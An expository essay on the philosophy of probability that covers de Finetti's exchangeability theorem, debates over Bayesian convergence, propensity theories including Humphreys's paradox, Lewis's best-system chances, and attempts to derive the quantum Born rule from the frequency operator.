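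| Prior | Credence in heads at the start | After 471 heads in 1,000 | After 471,000 heads in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5000 | 0.4711 | 0.4710 |
| As if after 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails | 0.5000 | 0.4974 | 0.4713 |
| Only 1/4 or 3/4 possible | 0.5000 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

All three women are coherent, and all three use Bayes's theorem correctly.

### What the unknown probability is

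De Finetti did not believe that a coin has an unknown probability of heads, θ. If probabilities are credences, an unknown probability would have to be a credence that nobody knows they have. He used exchangeability to make sense of a calculation in which θ appears in every line, without assuming that θ exists.

A person treats a series of tosses as exchangeable if her credence in a series of results depends only on how many heads it contains, not on their order. The woman with the uniform prior does this, giving HHT, HTH and THH a probability of 1/12 each before the first toss. Exchangeable tosses don't have to be independent. Her credence in heads on the second toss is 1/2 at the start but rises to 2/3 if the first toss lands heads, since a head is evidence that more will follow.

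De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of tosses as exchangeable has the credences of a person who is uncertain about a fixed probability. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give the exact statement. There is one and only one way μ of distributing a total weight of 1 over the numbers p from 0 to 1 such that, for every n, her credence in any particular series of n results with k heads is

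∫pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏdμ(p).

The expression inside the integral is the probability of that series for independent tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is p. Her credence is therefore a weighted average (a mixture) over such coins, with the weights μ serving as a prior. She only has to think that the order of the results doesn't matter, not that any of these coins exists.

The theorem also implies that if a subjectivist's credences are countably additive, she must be certain that the frequency of heads would converge to a limit, and μ then describes her credences about its value. De Finetti treats this limit, which frequentists use to define probability, as one more thing to have an opinion about. The subjectivist's opinion that it exists comes from her judgement that order is irrelevant.

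Judging the tosses exchangeable is a strong assumption. Suppose the first 1,000 tosses alternate HTHTHT… without a break. Almost anyone would bet heavily on heads at toss 1,001. The woman with the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 501/1,002, or 1/2, because her probability depends only on the counts, 500 heads and 500 tails. She could have avoided this by giving orderly sequences some credence at the start, but then she would not have treated the tosses as exchangeable.

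### Two tosses with exactly one head

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite series and can fail for a finite one. Suppose someone knows that exactly one of two tosses will land heads but has no idea which. She gives HT and TH a probability of 1/2 each. Her probabilities don't depend on the order, so the tosses are exchangeable.

Her credences are not a mixture of the kind in the theorem. She gives HH probability 0, so the average of p² must be 0, which puts all the weight on p = 0. She also gives TT probability 0, so the average of (1 − p)² must be 0, which puts all the weight on p = 1 and contradicts the first requirement. Gavalakis and colleagues credit the example to Persi Diaconis.

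Such credences cannot extend to a longer exchangeable series, because at least two of any three tosses must land the same way, so nobody can be certain that every pair will contain exactly one head. Diaconis (1977), in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*, showed that a person's credences come closer to a mixture the longer the series to which she could extend them.

Diaconis and Freedman (1980) showed in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* that if a person treats n tosses of a coin as exchangeable, some mixture of independent tosses with fixed probabilities gives every event in the first k tosses a probability within 2k/n of her own. If she would treat 10,000 tosses as exchangeable, her credences about the first ten differ by at most 0.002 from those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads. They also showed that no bound could shrink faster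 than k/n.

Their proof compares drawing balls from an urn with and without putting them back. Suppose she learns that 5,000 of the 10,000 tosses will land heads. Because order doesn't matter to her, the first tosses are then like draws from an urn with 5,000 balls marked H and 5,000 marked T, without putting any back. The probability that the first two draws are both H is 1/2 × 4,999/9,999, or 0.249975. If she put the first ball back, the draws would be independent and the probability would be 0.25. With only two balls in the urn, one of each kind, as in the conjuror's case, the two probabilities are 0 and 1/4.

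The finite version therefore replaces the unknown probability with the proportion of heads in a long but finite series of tosses. Finite frequentists called this proportion the probability. In this version it is only something a person is unsure about, so it may be 0.493 even for a coin she considers perfectly fair. If nobody will ever make 10,000 tosses, she can express her opinions as bets that both sides cancel unless the tosses take place.

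### Whose prior?

Many statisticians distrust this whole approach. In *Objections to Bayesian statistics*, Gelman (2008), himself a Bayesian, presents the case against it in the voice of an imaginary opponent. The article began as an April Fool's joke on his blog, but he then decided that the arguments deserved a serious answer. The opponent asks why anyone should believe another person's prior. Anyone who really trusted it could simply give that person the data and ask for their resulting opinion. The opponent also finds it suspicious that the right prior always seems to be one that makes the mathematics easy. The uniform prior is open to that complaint because it leads to simple integrals.

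The opponent also attacks judgements of exchangeability. Political scientists often treat the American states as exchangeable when estimating something about each one, and he objects that "the 50 states aren't exchangeable". A Bayesian can answer that exchangeability describes what she knows about the states, not the states themselves. But she usually knows how Texas differs from Vermont, and when she does, she shouldn't treat them as exchangeable.

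Priors raise the same problem that Reichenbach met with his rival rules for estimating a limit. One of those rules added 300/n to the observed frequency and gave 0.771 after the 1,000 tosses. A Bayesian gets the same answer if she starts as if she had already seen 1,314 heads and one tail. Reichenbach could not say what was wrong with the rule. De Finetti could say that he did not share the prior, but he could not call it irrational, because he required only that credences be coherent and that people update them by conditionalization.

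The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares coherence with consistency. A consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false, and we can criticise it for that. De Finetti's theory has no counterpart to truth, so it gives no grounds for calling coherent credences mistaken. Some Bayesians add a principle that ties credence to chance, which requires them to believe in chances. Ramsey preferred to judge habits of forming opinions. If someone habitually suspects yellow toadstools of being unwholesome, her best degree of confidence is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Frequencies then serve as a standard for credences, but they are not what "probability" means. Ramsey's standard also brings back the choice of a reference class, because the same toadstool may also be small, grow under a birch and smell of almonds, and the proportion that is unwholesome may differ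 among the classes these properties define.

### Do opinions converge?

Bayesians often reply that the choice of prior stops mattering as evidence accumulates. The first two women in the table held their initial opinions with very different firmness, but after a million tosses they differ by only 0.0003. The third never comes to agree with them, because she ruled out every value except 1/4 and 3/4 before the first toss.

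David Freedman proved a general result of this kind in 1963. Suppose that each trial has a fixed chance of giving each of finitely many outcomes. If a person's prior gives some credence to every neighbourhood of the true chances, her credences will, with probability 1, concentrate ever more tightly around those chances. With infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior that meets this condition can still lead a person, with probability 1, to near-certainty in a false hypothesis.

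The "probability 1" in Freedman's theorem is an objective chance. A fair coin's frequency of heads could converge to 1/3, which would mislead every sensible observer, but the chance of this is zero. De Finetti did not believe in objective chances, so the theorem in this form could not reassure him.

Another theorem uses only a person's credences. It applies to any statement whose truth an endless series of observations would settle, such as "heads will eventually stop coming up". As she conditionalizes on one toss after another, her credence in the statement approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This too holds with probability 1, but the probability is now her own credence before the first toss, so she is certain that she will arrive at the truth. Several philosophers, some of them Bayesians, have remarked that this gives nobody else a reason to think she will.

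### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), argues that the theorem is worse than unhelpful. He considers questions that no finite record can settle, such as whether heads will eventually stop coming up. We can call a Bayesian open-minded about this question if, whatever she has seen, some further tosses would leave her credence that heads will stop at 1/2 or more, and others would leave it below 1/2.

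She can then fail on some series of tosses, much as every method of verifying a limiting frequency of 1/2 failed on some series. Since she is open-minded, we can always find more tosses that push her credence back across 1/2. If we build a series by adding such tosses again and again, she changes her mind infinitely often and never settles on the right answer.

Such series are typical by at least one standard, which mathematicians define with a game. Two players take turns adding a block of results, of any finite length, to the record. One wants the Bayesian to settle on the truth, and the other wants to confuse her. The second player can always win, because on each turn he can add enough tosses to make her change her mind twice. The series that defeat her therefore count as typical in this sense, yet she must give the whole set of them a probability of zero.

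Belot's other example is a forecaster who announces a probability of snow for each coming day. She is well calibrated if, in the long run, her average forecast matches the proportion of snowy days, both among the days when she said 1/2 or more and among the days when she said less. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain that she will be well calibrated. But suppose that it snows on exactly those days when she gives snow a probability below 1/2. Then every one of her forecasts is wrong by at least 1/2, even though her probabilities are coherent.

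Belot admits that no other method does better on these problems, but he objects that a Bayesian may not even suspect that she will fail. She cannot fix this by adjusting her prior. If she moves a little credence to the series that would have defeated her, infinitely many others will defeat the new prior, and she will be certain that none of those will occur.

Bayesians can avoid this by giving up countable additivity, as de Finetti did for other reasons. Adam Elga argues in *Bayesian humility* that Bayesians who do so are free to doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) replies that these modest credences have a serious fault of their own, because they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. The appropriate degree of modesty may also depend on the question. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is typical, in Belot's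 mathematical sense, for several natural classes of problem, but untypical for some problems in every sufficiently complex class.

### Huttegger's reply

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, answers that nobody ever observes an endless series. If a statement concerns only the first million tosses, a million tosses will settle it, whatever the series. Endless series are an idealisation of long finite ones. And if someone gives every finite record some credence, each record can begin both a series on which her beliefs converge to the truth and one on which they don't, so no observation could reveal that hers will not converge.

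He makes this precise with a theory Kolmogorov published in 1948, in which the basic objects are events rather than individual endless series. Consider the set of all series that begin HHT, and the same set with the single series HHTTTT… removed. No finite number of tosses could reveal the difference, so it seems sensible to treat the two as one event. Kolmogorov's theory does this for any two sets that differ only by a set of probability zero. The series on which the Bayesian fails to converge to the truth have probability zero under her own prior, so the theory treats the set of them as the empty set, and convergence holds without exceptions.

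Huttegger foresees the complaint that he has merely hidden the failures more deeply, and he answers that the theory removes only distinctions too fine for any finite observation. That is not quite right, because the theory removes whatever a person's prior gives probability zero. Suppose she is 50% confident that a coin's limiting frequency is 0.5 and 50% confident that it is 0.6. No finite record can distinguish these two limits with certainty, but the theory keeps them apart because her prior gives each of them some probability. Belot's complaint was about her right to assign probability zero to what the theory removes. Huttegger's first point is much stronger and does not depend on this theory. A person who will see only finitely many tosses has little reason to worry about a failure that would take infinitely many to occur.

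But if only finite records matter, Bayesians also have to defend the claim that opinions converge on finite records. They can sometimes do this for two particular people. After 489,900 tosses, the first two women in the table will assign probabilities to heads on the next toss that differ by less than 0.01, whatever the results so far. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it doesn't matter whose credences we use to judge it. But for any number of tosses, there are priors stubborn enough that people who hold them will still disagree with the two women. The two women agree because both have come to rely on the frequency so far, which would be a poor guide if the coin began to behave differently on the next toss.

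## Probability as a tendency of the single trial

Most people would bet that the coin will keep behaving as it has, because they think neither the coin nor the tossing has changed. Propensity theorists develop this thought by treating the probability of heads as the strength of a physical tendency. They hold that this tendency is present on every toss, even if someone tosses a coin only once and then melts it down.

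### What explains the frequencies

Suppose a coin lands heads 471 times in 1,000 tosses and 509 times in the next 1,000. If each toss independently has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads, the frequency in a batch of 1,000 has a more than 99.8% probability of being within 0.05 of 1/2. A constant chance therefore explains why both frequencies are near 1/2, and so near each other. As Hájek objected to finite frequentists, a chance cannot explain this if it is the frequency itself. A limiting frequency cannot explain it either, because it is compatible with any results in the first 2,000 tosses.

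A frequentist could answer, much as Venn did, that steady proportions are a basic fact and that calling them the effect of a probability adds nothing. She can also agree that the coin's shape causes the frequencies and still use the word "probability" only for the frequencies. So the argument only persuades people who want probabilities to explain something, but that includes most physicists.

The explanation ends with another probability, 99.8%. Frequentists who tried to read such a number as a frequency faced a regress, which propensity theorists avoid by treating 1,000 tosses in a row as one trial of a larger set-up. The 99.8% is then the strength of that set-up's tendency to give a frequency near 1/2.

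Hájek also imagines a man who gets better at darts as he practises. Suppose his chance of hitting the bullseye on throw n is 0.9 − 0.8/n, so it is 0.1 on the first throw and 0.7 on the fourth. If he threw forever, and the throws were otherwise independent, his frequency of hits would converge to 0.9 with probability 1, but his chance would be below 0.9 on every throw. A frequentist can reply that we should use a different series for each throw, such as the fourth throws of many men exactly like him. That is sensible, but she is then using the physical conditions of the throw to choose the series.

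### Popper's two dice

Karl Popper thought that anyone who makes this choice has stopped being a frequentist. He had been one himself until 1953, according to *Analysis of classical and quantum mechanical concepts of probability* (2024). In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), part of which first appeared in 1957, Popper denied that the supposed contradictions in von Mises had changed his mind, since he believed Wald and Church had cleared them up. He changed his mind because of a simple example.

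Suppose a die is loaded so that it lands on six about a quarter of the time. Somebody makes a long series of throws with it, but uses a fair die for two or three of them. Each throw of the fair die surely has a probability of 1/6 of giving a six, although it belongs to a series in which the frequency is 1/4. A frequentist will say that it also belongs to another series, the throws of fair dice, in which the frequency is 1/6. But then she has to explain why the second series determines its probability and the first doesn't. She can't appeal to the throws that belong to both series, because the frequency of sixes among two or three throws can't be 1/6.

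The obvious explanation is that a fair die produced these throws. The frequentist must therefore accept only series whose members all come from the same "generating conditions". Popper argued that the probability then belongs to those conditions, even if they occur only once.

He called the objection decisive, which is too strong. Von Mises gave single throws no probability, so he never had to choose between the two series. Vervoort specifies the conditions of an experiment in detail and still takes the frequency as the probability. But the example does show that someone who wants a probability for each throw has to look at how the throw came about. Eagle (2004) attacks the propensity view at length in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*, but grants that frequentists had followed the rule about repeated conditions as good method without being able to explain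 why it was good.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce had suggested something similar in 1910, when he wrote that a die has a "would-be", rather like a person's habit. Peirce considered this a property of the die, but Popper attributed the propensity to the whole arrangement, because the probabilities depend on more than the object itself. A penny dropped on soft sand or mud may come to rest on its edge, so heads and tails are both less probable there than for the same penny on a tennis court.

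### Two slits

Quantum theory mattered more to Popper than dice. Physicists can send electrons one at a time towards a barrier with two slits, and each electron that gets through leaves a single dot on a screen behind it. When both slits are open, the dots build up into stripes. Fewer electrons land in the gaps between the stripes than when only one slit is open, so opening the second slit makes an electron less likely to land there.

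In the theory, each slit contributes a number called an amplitude, and the squared size of the total gives the probability (the Born rule). Suppose each slit alone gives a small region of the screen an amplitude of size 0.1, and so a probability of 0.01. If the amplitudes have the same sign, the probability with both slits open is 0.2², or 0.04, which is twice the sum of the separate probabilities, and if they have opposite signs, it is 0.

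*Born's rule from epistemic assumptions* (2024) reports that the two-slit experiment convinced Popper that probabilities must be physically real. Popper described it as something like a crucial experiment against the purely statistical view. It is not quite decisive, because a frequentist can count the dots with one slit open, count them again with both open, and report two different frequencies for two different experiments. Also, the quantities that cancel are amplitudes, not probabilities. The experiment does make it hard to treat the probabilities as mere ignorance about which slit the electron went through, and many physicists of the time appealed to ignorance when they were in difficulty. It also suggests that the explanation applies to each trial, since an electron alone in the apparatus still almost never lands in the middle of a gap in the pattern.

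### One trial or a long series

Popper's early writings left it unclear what a propensity is a tendency to do. Donald Gillies, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, distinguished two answers. On a long-run theory, which he prefers, a fair die and the way we throw it have a very strong tendency to give threes about one sixth of the time in a long series of throws. The number 1/6 describes the result of that tendency, not its strength. On a single-case theory, such as Ronald Giere's, the die has a rather weak tendency to land on three on this throw, and 1/6 measures the strength of that tendency.

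Gillies's version stays close to what people can test, and it does not need an infinite series. But it shares a problem with frequentism. A fair die can land on three every time, so the set-up does not guarantee a frequency near 1/6. *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* objects that the definition requires a connection between probability and frequency that does not itself involve probability, and that no such connection exists. If a set-up did guarantee between 450 and 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, the tosses would not be independent, because after 550 heads in the first 900, the last 100 would all have to be tails. Eagle makes the same objection to infinite series, but it fails there because later tails never have to make up for a finite run of heads. Gillies could say instead that the set-up has only a very strong tendency to keep within the range, but that tendency is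 a single-case propensity, with the whole series as the single trial.

The single-case theory avoids this and gives probabilities even to unrepeatable events, but it has trouble explaining why a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. If the laws of mechanics and the exact speed and spin of a toss determine how the coin lands, then its propensity to land heads on that toss is 1 or 0. Giere accepted this and treated the probabilities of classical physics as a useful fiction. Eagle finds this unacceptable because physicists use such probabilities very successfully to explain the behaviour of gases. One can recover the 1/2 by describing the conditions loosely, as "a person tosses the coin in the ordinary way", but then somebody has to decide which details to leave out, which is the reference class problem again.

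### Is "propensity" only a name?

Critics say that propensity theorists explain frequencies the way a doctor in a Molière play explains why opium puts people to sleep, which is that it has a "dormitive virtue". In the critics' version of the theory, a coin lands heads about half the time because it has a tendency to do so.

Popper answered by comparing propensities to forces, which nobody sees either. Physicists introduced forces to explain accelerations and kept the idea because it was useful. The comparison has some merit, because a constant, independent propensity of 1/2 implies much more than the frequency it was brought in to explain. It implies that three heads in a row have a probability of 1/8, that two batches of 1,000 tosses will seldom differ by more than 50 heads, and that long alternating blocks of heads and tails will almost never occur. An experimenter could find any of these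 implications to be wrong, whereas the doctor's explanation has no such implications to test.

But these consequences come from the probability calculus, and propensity theorists still have to explain why propensities obey it. Frequencies satisfy the axioms because of how counting works, and subjectivists can defend the axioms with Dutch book arguments. Christopher Hitchcock, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that experiments revealed that electric charge comes in two kinds and that like charges repel. It is hard to think of an experiment that would show propensities to be additive. One could stipulate that they are, but as the encyclopedia remarks, defining something, such as a witch, does not show that it exists. The objection that propensities are empty therefore seems unfair when they are part of a scientific theory, but much fairer when they are offered as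 a definition of probability.

### Humphreys's paradox

In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that propensities cannot obey the calculus. Take a source with a propensity of 0.8 to send a photon to a half-silvered mirror. A photon that reaches the mirror has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through, and one that doesn't reach it can't pass. The probability that a photon passes is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and Bayes's theorem gives the inverse probability, that the photon reached the mirror given that it passed:

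P(reached | passed) = (0.5 × 0.8)/0.4 = 1.

By the same method, the probability that a photon reached the mirror given that it did not pass is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. But if propensities are causal tendencies, what happens at the mirror cannot alter the source's earlier tendency to send a photon there. The answer should then be 0.8 whether or not the photon passes, which contradicts the probability calculus.

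The same difficulty arises with Popper's two dice. If we pick one at random and throw a six, the probability that we picked the loaded die is 3/5. This probability can't be a tendency of the six to make us pick that die, because we picked the die before we threw it.

Some propensity theorists accept the conclusion. *Potentiality realism* (2023) treats the paradox as a theorem showing that propensities are not probabilities. On this view, propensities cause frequencies and we learn about them from those frequencies, but Bayes's theorem does not apply to them. This position is consistent, but it means that a theory of propensities no longer explains what probabilities are. Others change the axioms of probability. *A note on probability and Hilbert's VI problem* (2015) observes that Alfréd Rényi's system, which starts from conditional probabilities, can leave the inverse conditional probability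 undefined, although in an extended version of the paradox Rényi's axioms still supply values that should not exist.

A simpler reply is that all the propensities belong to the set-up before anything happens. Before we pick a die, the set-up has a propensity of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 to give the loaded die and a six, and of 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 to give the fair die and a six. The 3/5 is 1/8 divided by the sum of 1/8 and 1/12. Eagle complains that this does little more than redescribe the calculus. But a number calculated from propensities need not be a propensity, just as the ratio of two lengths is not a length. The reply fails if somebody chose the die deliberately and won't tell us which it is. We can still be 3/5 confident that it is the loaded one, but this probability is only a credence, because no chance process with a propensity of 1/2 selected the die. *Probability, propensity and probabilities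 of propensities (and of probabilities)* (2016) makes a similar concession about the unknown contents of a box.

### Lewis's best summary of the world

David Lewis wanted chances that do not depend on anyone's beliefs, but he did not want hidden tendencies. He started from a view of laws that goes back to Ramsey, which compares all the true theories of the world's whole history. A simple theory may describe little of that history, and describing more can make a theory extremely long. The laws of nature belong to the theory that best balances simplicity against strength, meaning how informative it is. Lewis then let theories assign probabilities, and judged them also by fit, which is the probability that a theory gives to what actually happens. Chances are the probabilities assigned by the theory that best balances simplicity, strength and fit.

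Suppose that a world's entire history consists of 1,000 coin tosses, 471 of them heads. A complete list of the results fits perfectly but is very long. The theory that each toss independently has a 1/2 chance of heads is short. Changing the chance to 0.471 improves the fit only slightly, making the actual results about 5.4 times as probable. The theory with a chance of 1/2 may well be the best overall because it is simpler. If there were instead a million tosses with 471,000 heads, a chance of 0.471 would make the results more than 10⁷³⁰ times as probable as a chance of 1/2 would, and no small gain in simplicity could compensate for that.

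This account revives finite frequentism, but it takes chances from a theory instead of a fraction. What actually happens determines the chances, so nobody has to imagine endless tossing. Because the theory also covers other coins, a coin tossed once or 1,001 times can have a chance of exactly 1/2. Irrational chances are possible too, because a smooth law can fit the results for electrons at many different angles. The argument from explanation also loses some of its force. One coin's 1,000 tosses are a tiny part of the history that fixes its chance, so citing the chance relates them to a much larger pattern instead of merely repeating their frequency.

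Other difficulties return in Lewis's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the world's actual history may mislead us about its chances, just as 600 heads in 1,000 tosses may mislead us about a fair coin. His account allows this for one coin but not for the whole world. In a universe with infinitely many independent tosses, every particular series has probability 0 on any theory that puts the chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1, so fit no longer distinguishes a chance of 1/2 from one of 2/3. Adam Elga proposed asking instead whether the history is typical of the theory, but "typical" then needs a definition.

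Simplicity may also depend on who judges it. Any theory becomes short if we abbreviate it to a single letter, so Lewis required theories to use words for natural properties. Some empiricists doubt that there is a fact about which properties are natural. Lewis admitted that the right balance between simplicity and strength might depend partly on human psychology, but he hoped that one theory would turn out best by any reasonable standard.

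### Why credence should follow chance

Lewis's Principal Principle, on which credence should match known chance, also covers people who don't know the chance. If a woman is 50% confident that a coin's chance of heads is 0.4 and 50% confident that it is 0.6, her credence in heads should be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, which is 0.5. The principle gives propensity theorists a possible reason to think that chances obey the probability axioms. Rational credences obey the axioms, so if they must match known chances, those chances must obey the axioms too.

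That argument assumes the principle, which propensity theorists have trouble defending. In a passage that Eagle quotes, Lewis told his opponents not to call anything "chance" unless they had shown that knowledge of it "could constrain rational credence". If someone asks why a propensity of 0.9 should make her confident, we can answer that people who bet according to propensities will probably do well, but this "probably" is also a propensity, so she can ask the same question about it. We could instead say that guiding credence is part of what "chance" means, but that leaves open whether anything in the world fits that meaning.

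Lewis's account does better here, at least at first. His chances summarise what actually happens, so people who use them for all the bets in the world's history will roughly break even, with no need to add "probably". But his account also makes the principle contradict itself. In the world of 1,000 tosses, a chance of 1/2 gives 1,000 heads a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is not zero. If all the tosses did land heads, the best summary would be "every toss lands heads", and the chance would not have been 1/2. Given a chance of 1/2, the principle therefore requires a credence of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ in 1,000 heads, but logic requires a credence of 0. Lewis eventually amended the principle to remove the contradiction. It does not arise for a propensity theorist, because a coin with a propensity of 1/2 could land heads every time.

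### How to measure a propensity

That freedom makes propensities hard to determine. A coin with any propensity strictly between 0 and 1 to land heads can produce any finite record of independent tosses. Gillies objected that this makes single-case propensities untestable.

Likewise, if a scale's errors follow the normal curve, any list of readings is logically compatible with any weight, though some lists are extremely improbable. We don't conclude that weight has no meaning, or that an object weighs whatever the average of infinitely many readings would be. A propensity theorist can use the Bayesian calculation from the last section and let θ stand for the coin's real propensity. If the tosses are independent and θ stays constant, the Principal Principle supplies the probability of the record for each value of θ. After 471 heads in 1,000 tosses, the woman with the uniform prior can then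 be almost certain that the propensity is below 0.9. She may be wrong, and no observation can prove that she isn't. But the propensity was there on each toss, so the meaning of her claim doesn't depend on tosses that nobody made. For her, the gap between a finite record and a probability is a problem of evidence, while for a hypothetical frequentist it is also a problem about what the probability is.

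Using observed frequencies as evidence of a propensity depends on the assumption that the observations are independent. Popper describes a gambler who wins or loses a shilling on each toss of a fair coin. We record "Red" after every toss that leaves him in debt and "Blue" after every other toss. At any late stage of the game, the probability of Red is close to 1/2. Someone who tossed once a second for a year would have over 31 million observations, but the frequencies of the two colours would more likely than not differ by more than 2/3, with one above 5/6 and the other below 1/6. A gambler who is deep in debt stays in debt for a long time, so the observations are not independent, and all of them come from a single run of the game. To measure the propensity, we would have to restart the game many times.

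Besides counting outcomes, an experimenter can examine the object that produces them. If a die keeps landing on six about a quarter of the time, Popper recommends finding its centre of gravity and perhaps X-raying it. A piece of lead inside would support the statistics, and finding none would leave the frequency unexplained. In standard quantum theory, the tilted electron has no hidden feature comparable to the lead. Physicists prepare every electron in the same quantum state, and they can calculate the probability of 0.8536 only from that state.

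## Deriving quantum probabilities from infinitely many copies

To get 0.8536 from the electron's state, physicists need a rule that turns states into probabilities, and textbooks usually postulate one. Since the 1960s some physicists have tried to derive the rule instead. They treat the probability as a frequency in an infinite collection of identically prepared electrons, and argue that the rest of quantum theory fixes that frequency. If the argument works, it gives hypothetical frequentists a reason why the frequency in endless electron trials must have one particular limit, which they never had for coins.

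### States, observables and the Born rule

The state of a quantum system is a vector, which we can picture as an arrow of length 1. Suppose a physicist measures an electron's spin along some axis. Let u be the state in which the result is certain to be "up", and d the state in which it is certain to be "down". These two arrows are perpendicular, and every other state of the spin combines them:

ψ = au + bd.

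The numbers a and b are amplitudes. They can be complex, but only their sizes matter here. Since ψ has length 1, Pythagoras's theorem gives |a|² + |b|² = 1.

An observable is a measurable quantity. Physicists represent it by an operator, which turns each arrow into another. If the operator only multiplies an arrow by a number, the arrow is an eigenstate of the observable and the number is its eigenvalue. The operator P for "the result is up" leaves u unchanged and shrinks d to zero, so u and d are eigenstates with eigenvalues 1 and 0. P turns ψ into au, which is a multiple of ψ only if a or b is zero.

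Two rules connect this mathematics with experiments:

1. Definite outcomes: if a system is in an eigenstate of an observable, a measurement of that observable is certain to give the eigenvalue.
2. The Born rule: if the electron is in the state ψ, the probability of "up" is |a|² and the probability of "down" is |b|².

For an axis tilted by about 53 degrees from the direction in which the electron's spin was certain to be "up", a is √0.8 and b is √0.2, so the Born rule gives "up" a probability of 0.8. The rule of definite outcomes covers only the cases in which that probability is 1 or 0, so on its own it gives no prediction for ψ along this axis.

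In 1970 the physicist Leslie Ballentine defended a reading of quantum mechanics that suits frequentists well. On this ensemble reading, ψ describes all the electrons that somebody might prepare in the same way, rather than a single electron, and the 0.8 is the fraction of them that would give "up". Ballentine meant a conceptual, infinite set. It can't be the 1,000 electrons in an actual experiment, of which perhaps 783 give "up". His reading therefore depends on the same imaginary trials that caused so much trouble for coins, and it also assumes the Born rule.

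### The frequency operator

Hartle (1968), in *Quantum Mechanics of Individual Systems*, began with the single system instead. He defined its state as a list of every proposition that a measurement could test, each marked true, false or indefinite. For an electron in the state ψ, "the spin is up" is indefinite, and the theory predicts nothing about a single measurement. Hartle then treated infinitely many electrons, all in the state ψ, as one system and asked whether the frequency of "up" is definite for that system. If it is, the rule of definite outcomes predicts the frequency with certainty, without mentioning probability. David Finkelstein had made a similar proposal in 1963.

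The frequency is an observable like any other, and three electrons are enough to show how its operator works. Their combined state is ψψψ, and we can multiply it out as in school algebra, keeping the electrons in order:

ψψψ = a³uuu + a²b(uud + udu + duu) + ab²(udd + dud + ddu) + b³ddd.

The frequency operator F₃ multiplies each term by its fraction of u's, so it leaves uuu alone and multiplies uud by 2/3. With |a|² = 0.8, the state divides up like this:

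| Frequency of "up" | Terms | Squared size of this part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uuu | 0.512 |
| 2/3 | uud, udu, duu | 0.384 |
| 1/3 | udd, dud, ddu | 0.096 |
| 0 | ddd | 0.008 |

F₃ multiplies different parts of ψψψ by different numbers, so ψψψ is not an eigenstate of F₃. Averaging the frequencies with the squared sizes as weights gives exactly 0.8. *Indeterminate Probabilities and the Weak Quantum Law of Large Numbers* (2015) points out that this average equals the Born value for any number of copies. But we would have to use the Born rule to treat it as the average result of experiments.

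Finkelstein and Hartle had a better argument. For N electrons the operator is

F = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N)/N,

where P₁ applies P to the first electron and ignores the rest, and so on. Write Ψ for the state of N electrons that are all in the state ψ, and q for |a|². If Ψ were an eigenstate with eigenvalue q, then FΨ − qΨ would be zero. To find its actual length, we write it as a sum of N arrows divided by N. The first of these arrows is (P₁ − q)Ψ, in which the first electron's state has changed from ψ to

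(1 − q)au − qbd,

while all the others remain in ψ. Its squared length is (1 − q)²q + q²(1 − q), which equals q(1 − q). The changed state is also perpendicular to ψ, so the N arrows, each of which changes a different electron, are perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of their sum is Nq(1 − q). Dividing the sum by N divides its squared length by N², which leaves

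squared error = q(1 − q)/N.

This is the same calculation that proved the weak law of large numbers, but it uses the lengths of arrows instead of average errors. If q is 0.8 and N is 10,000, the squared error is 0.16/10,000 and the error is 0.004, so the operator turns Ψ into something very close to 0.8Ψ.

Finkelstein concluded that Ψ is nearly an eigenstate, but in 1990 Euan Squires pointed out that in another sense it is far from one. The largest part of Ψ with a single frequency is the part with exactly 8,000 ups, and its squared size is about 1/√(2π × 1,600), or 1% of the total. The nearest true eigenstate is therefore at an angle of about 84 degrees to Ψ. The angle grows with more copies. For a million electrons, the error falls to 0.0004, but the largest part has only 0.1% of the total squared size.

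Both calculations are correct because Ψ is spread thinly over many frequencies close to 0.8. Those from 0.79 to 0.81 carry about 98.8% of its squared size. So Squires's point gives us no reason to expect a frequency far from 0.8, but it does mean that we cannot apply the rule of definite outcomes to any finite number of copies. Ignoring the remaining 1.2% because it is small would assume the Born rule, which is our only reason so far to expect parts of small squared size not to turn up.

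Hartle responded by making the number of copies infinite. He applied F to the first N electrons of an infinite collection. The error goes to zero as N grows, so he concluded that the infinite state, Ψ∞, is an exact eigenstate of the limiting operator F∞, with eigenvalue q. He also covered repeated measurements on a single system by treating the results stored in the apparatus as the copies.

### From finitely many copies to infinitely many

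In *Properties of the frequency operator do not imply the quantum probability postulate*, Caves and Schack (2005) found this programme "flawed at every step", starting with the move to infinity. The overlap between two states, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, is √0.8 for ψ and u. For 100 copies of each, we multiply the overlaps and get about 0.00001, and for infinitely many we get zero. Ψ∞ is likewise perpendicular to every endless sequence of definite results, such as uuduu…. We built ψψψ by adding sequences of three definite results, but no sum of endless sequences gives Ψ∞. Caves and Schack concluded that the finite operators determine F∞ only for sequences of definite results, where we can read off the frequency, and leave its effect on Ψ∞ open.

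This seems too strong as mathematics, because the distance between FΨ∞ and qΨ∞ goes to zero, which is what convergence ordinarily means. Das Gupta's own formula for the error, in *Born Rule and Finkelstein-Hartle Frequency Operator Revisited* (2011), implies that the one approaches the other, although he denies it. Landsman (2008), in *Macroscopic observables and the Born rule I. Long run frequencies*, proves the same limit rigorously. It remains doubtful whether we can infer from the limit what anyone would find by measuring infinitely many electrons. The limit depends on using length to decide which differences are negligible, and nobody has yet explained what the length of an arrow has to do with the results of experiments.

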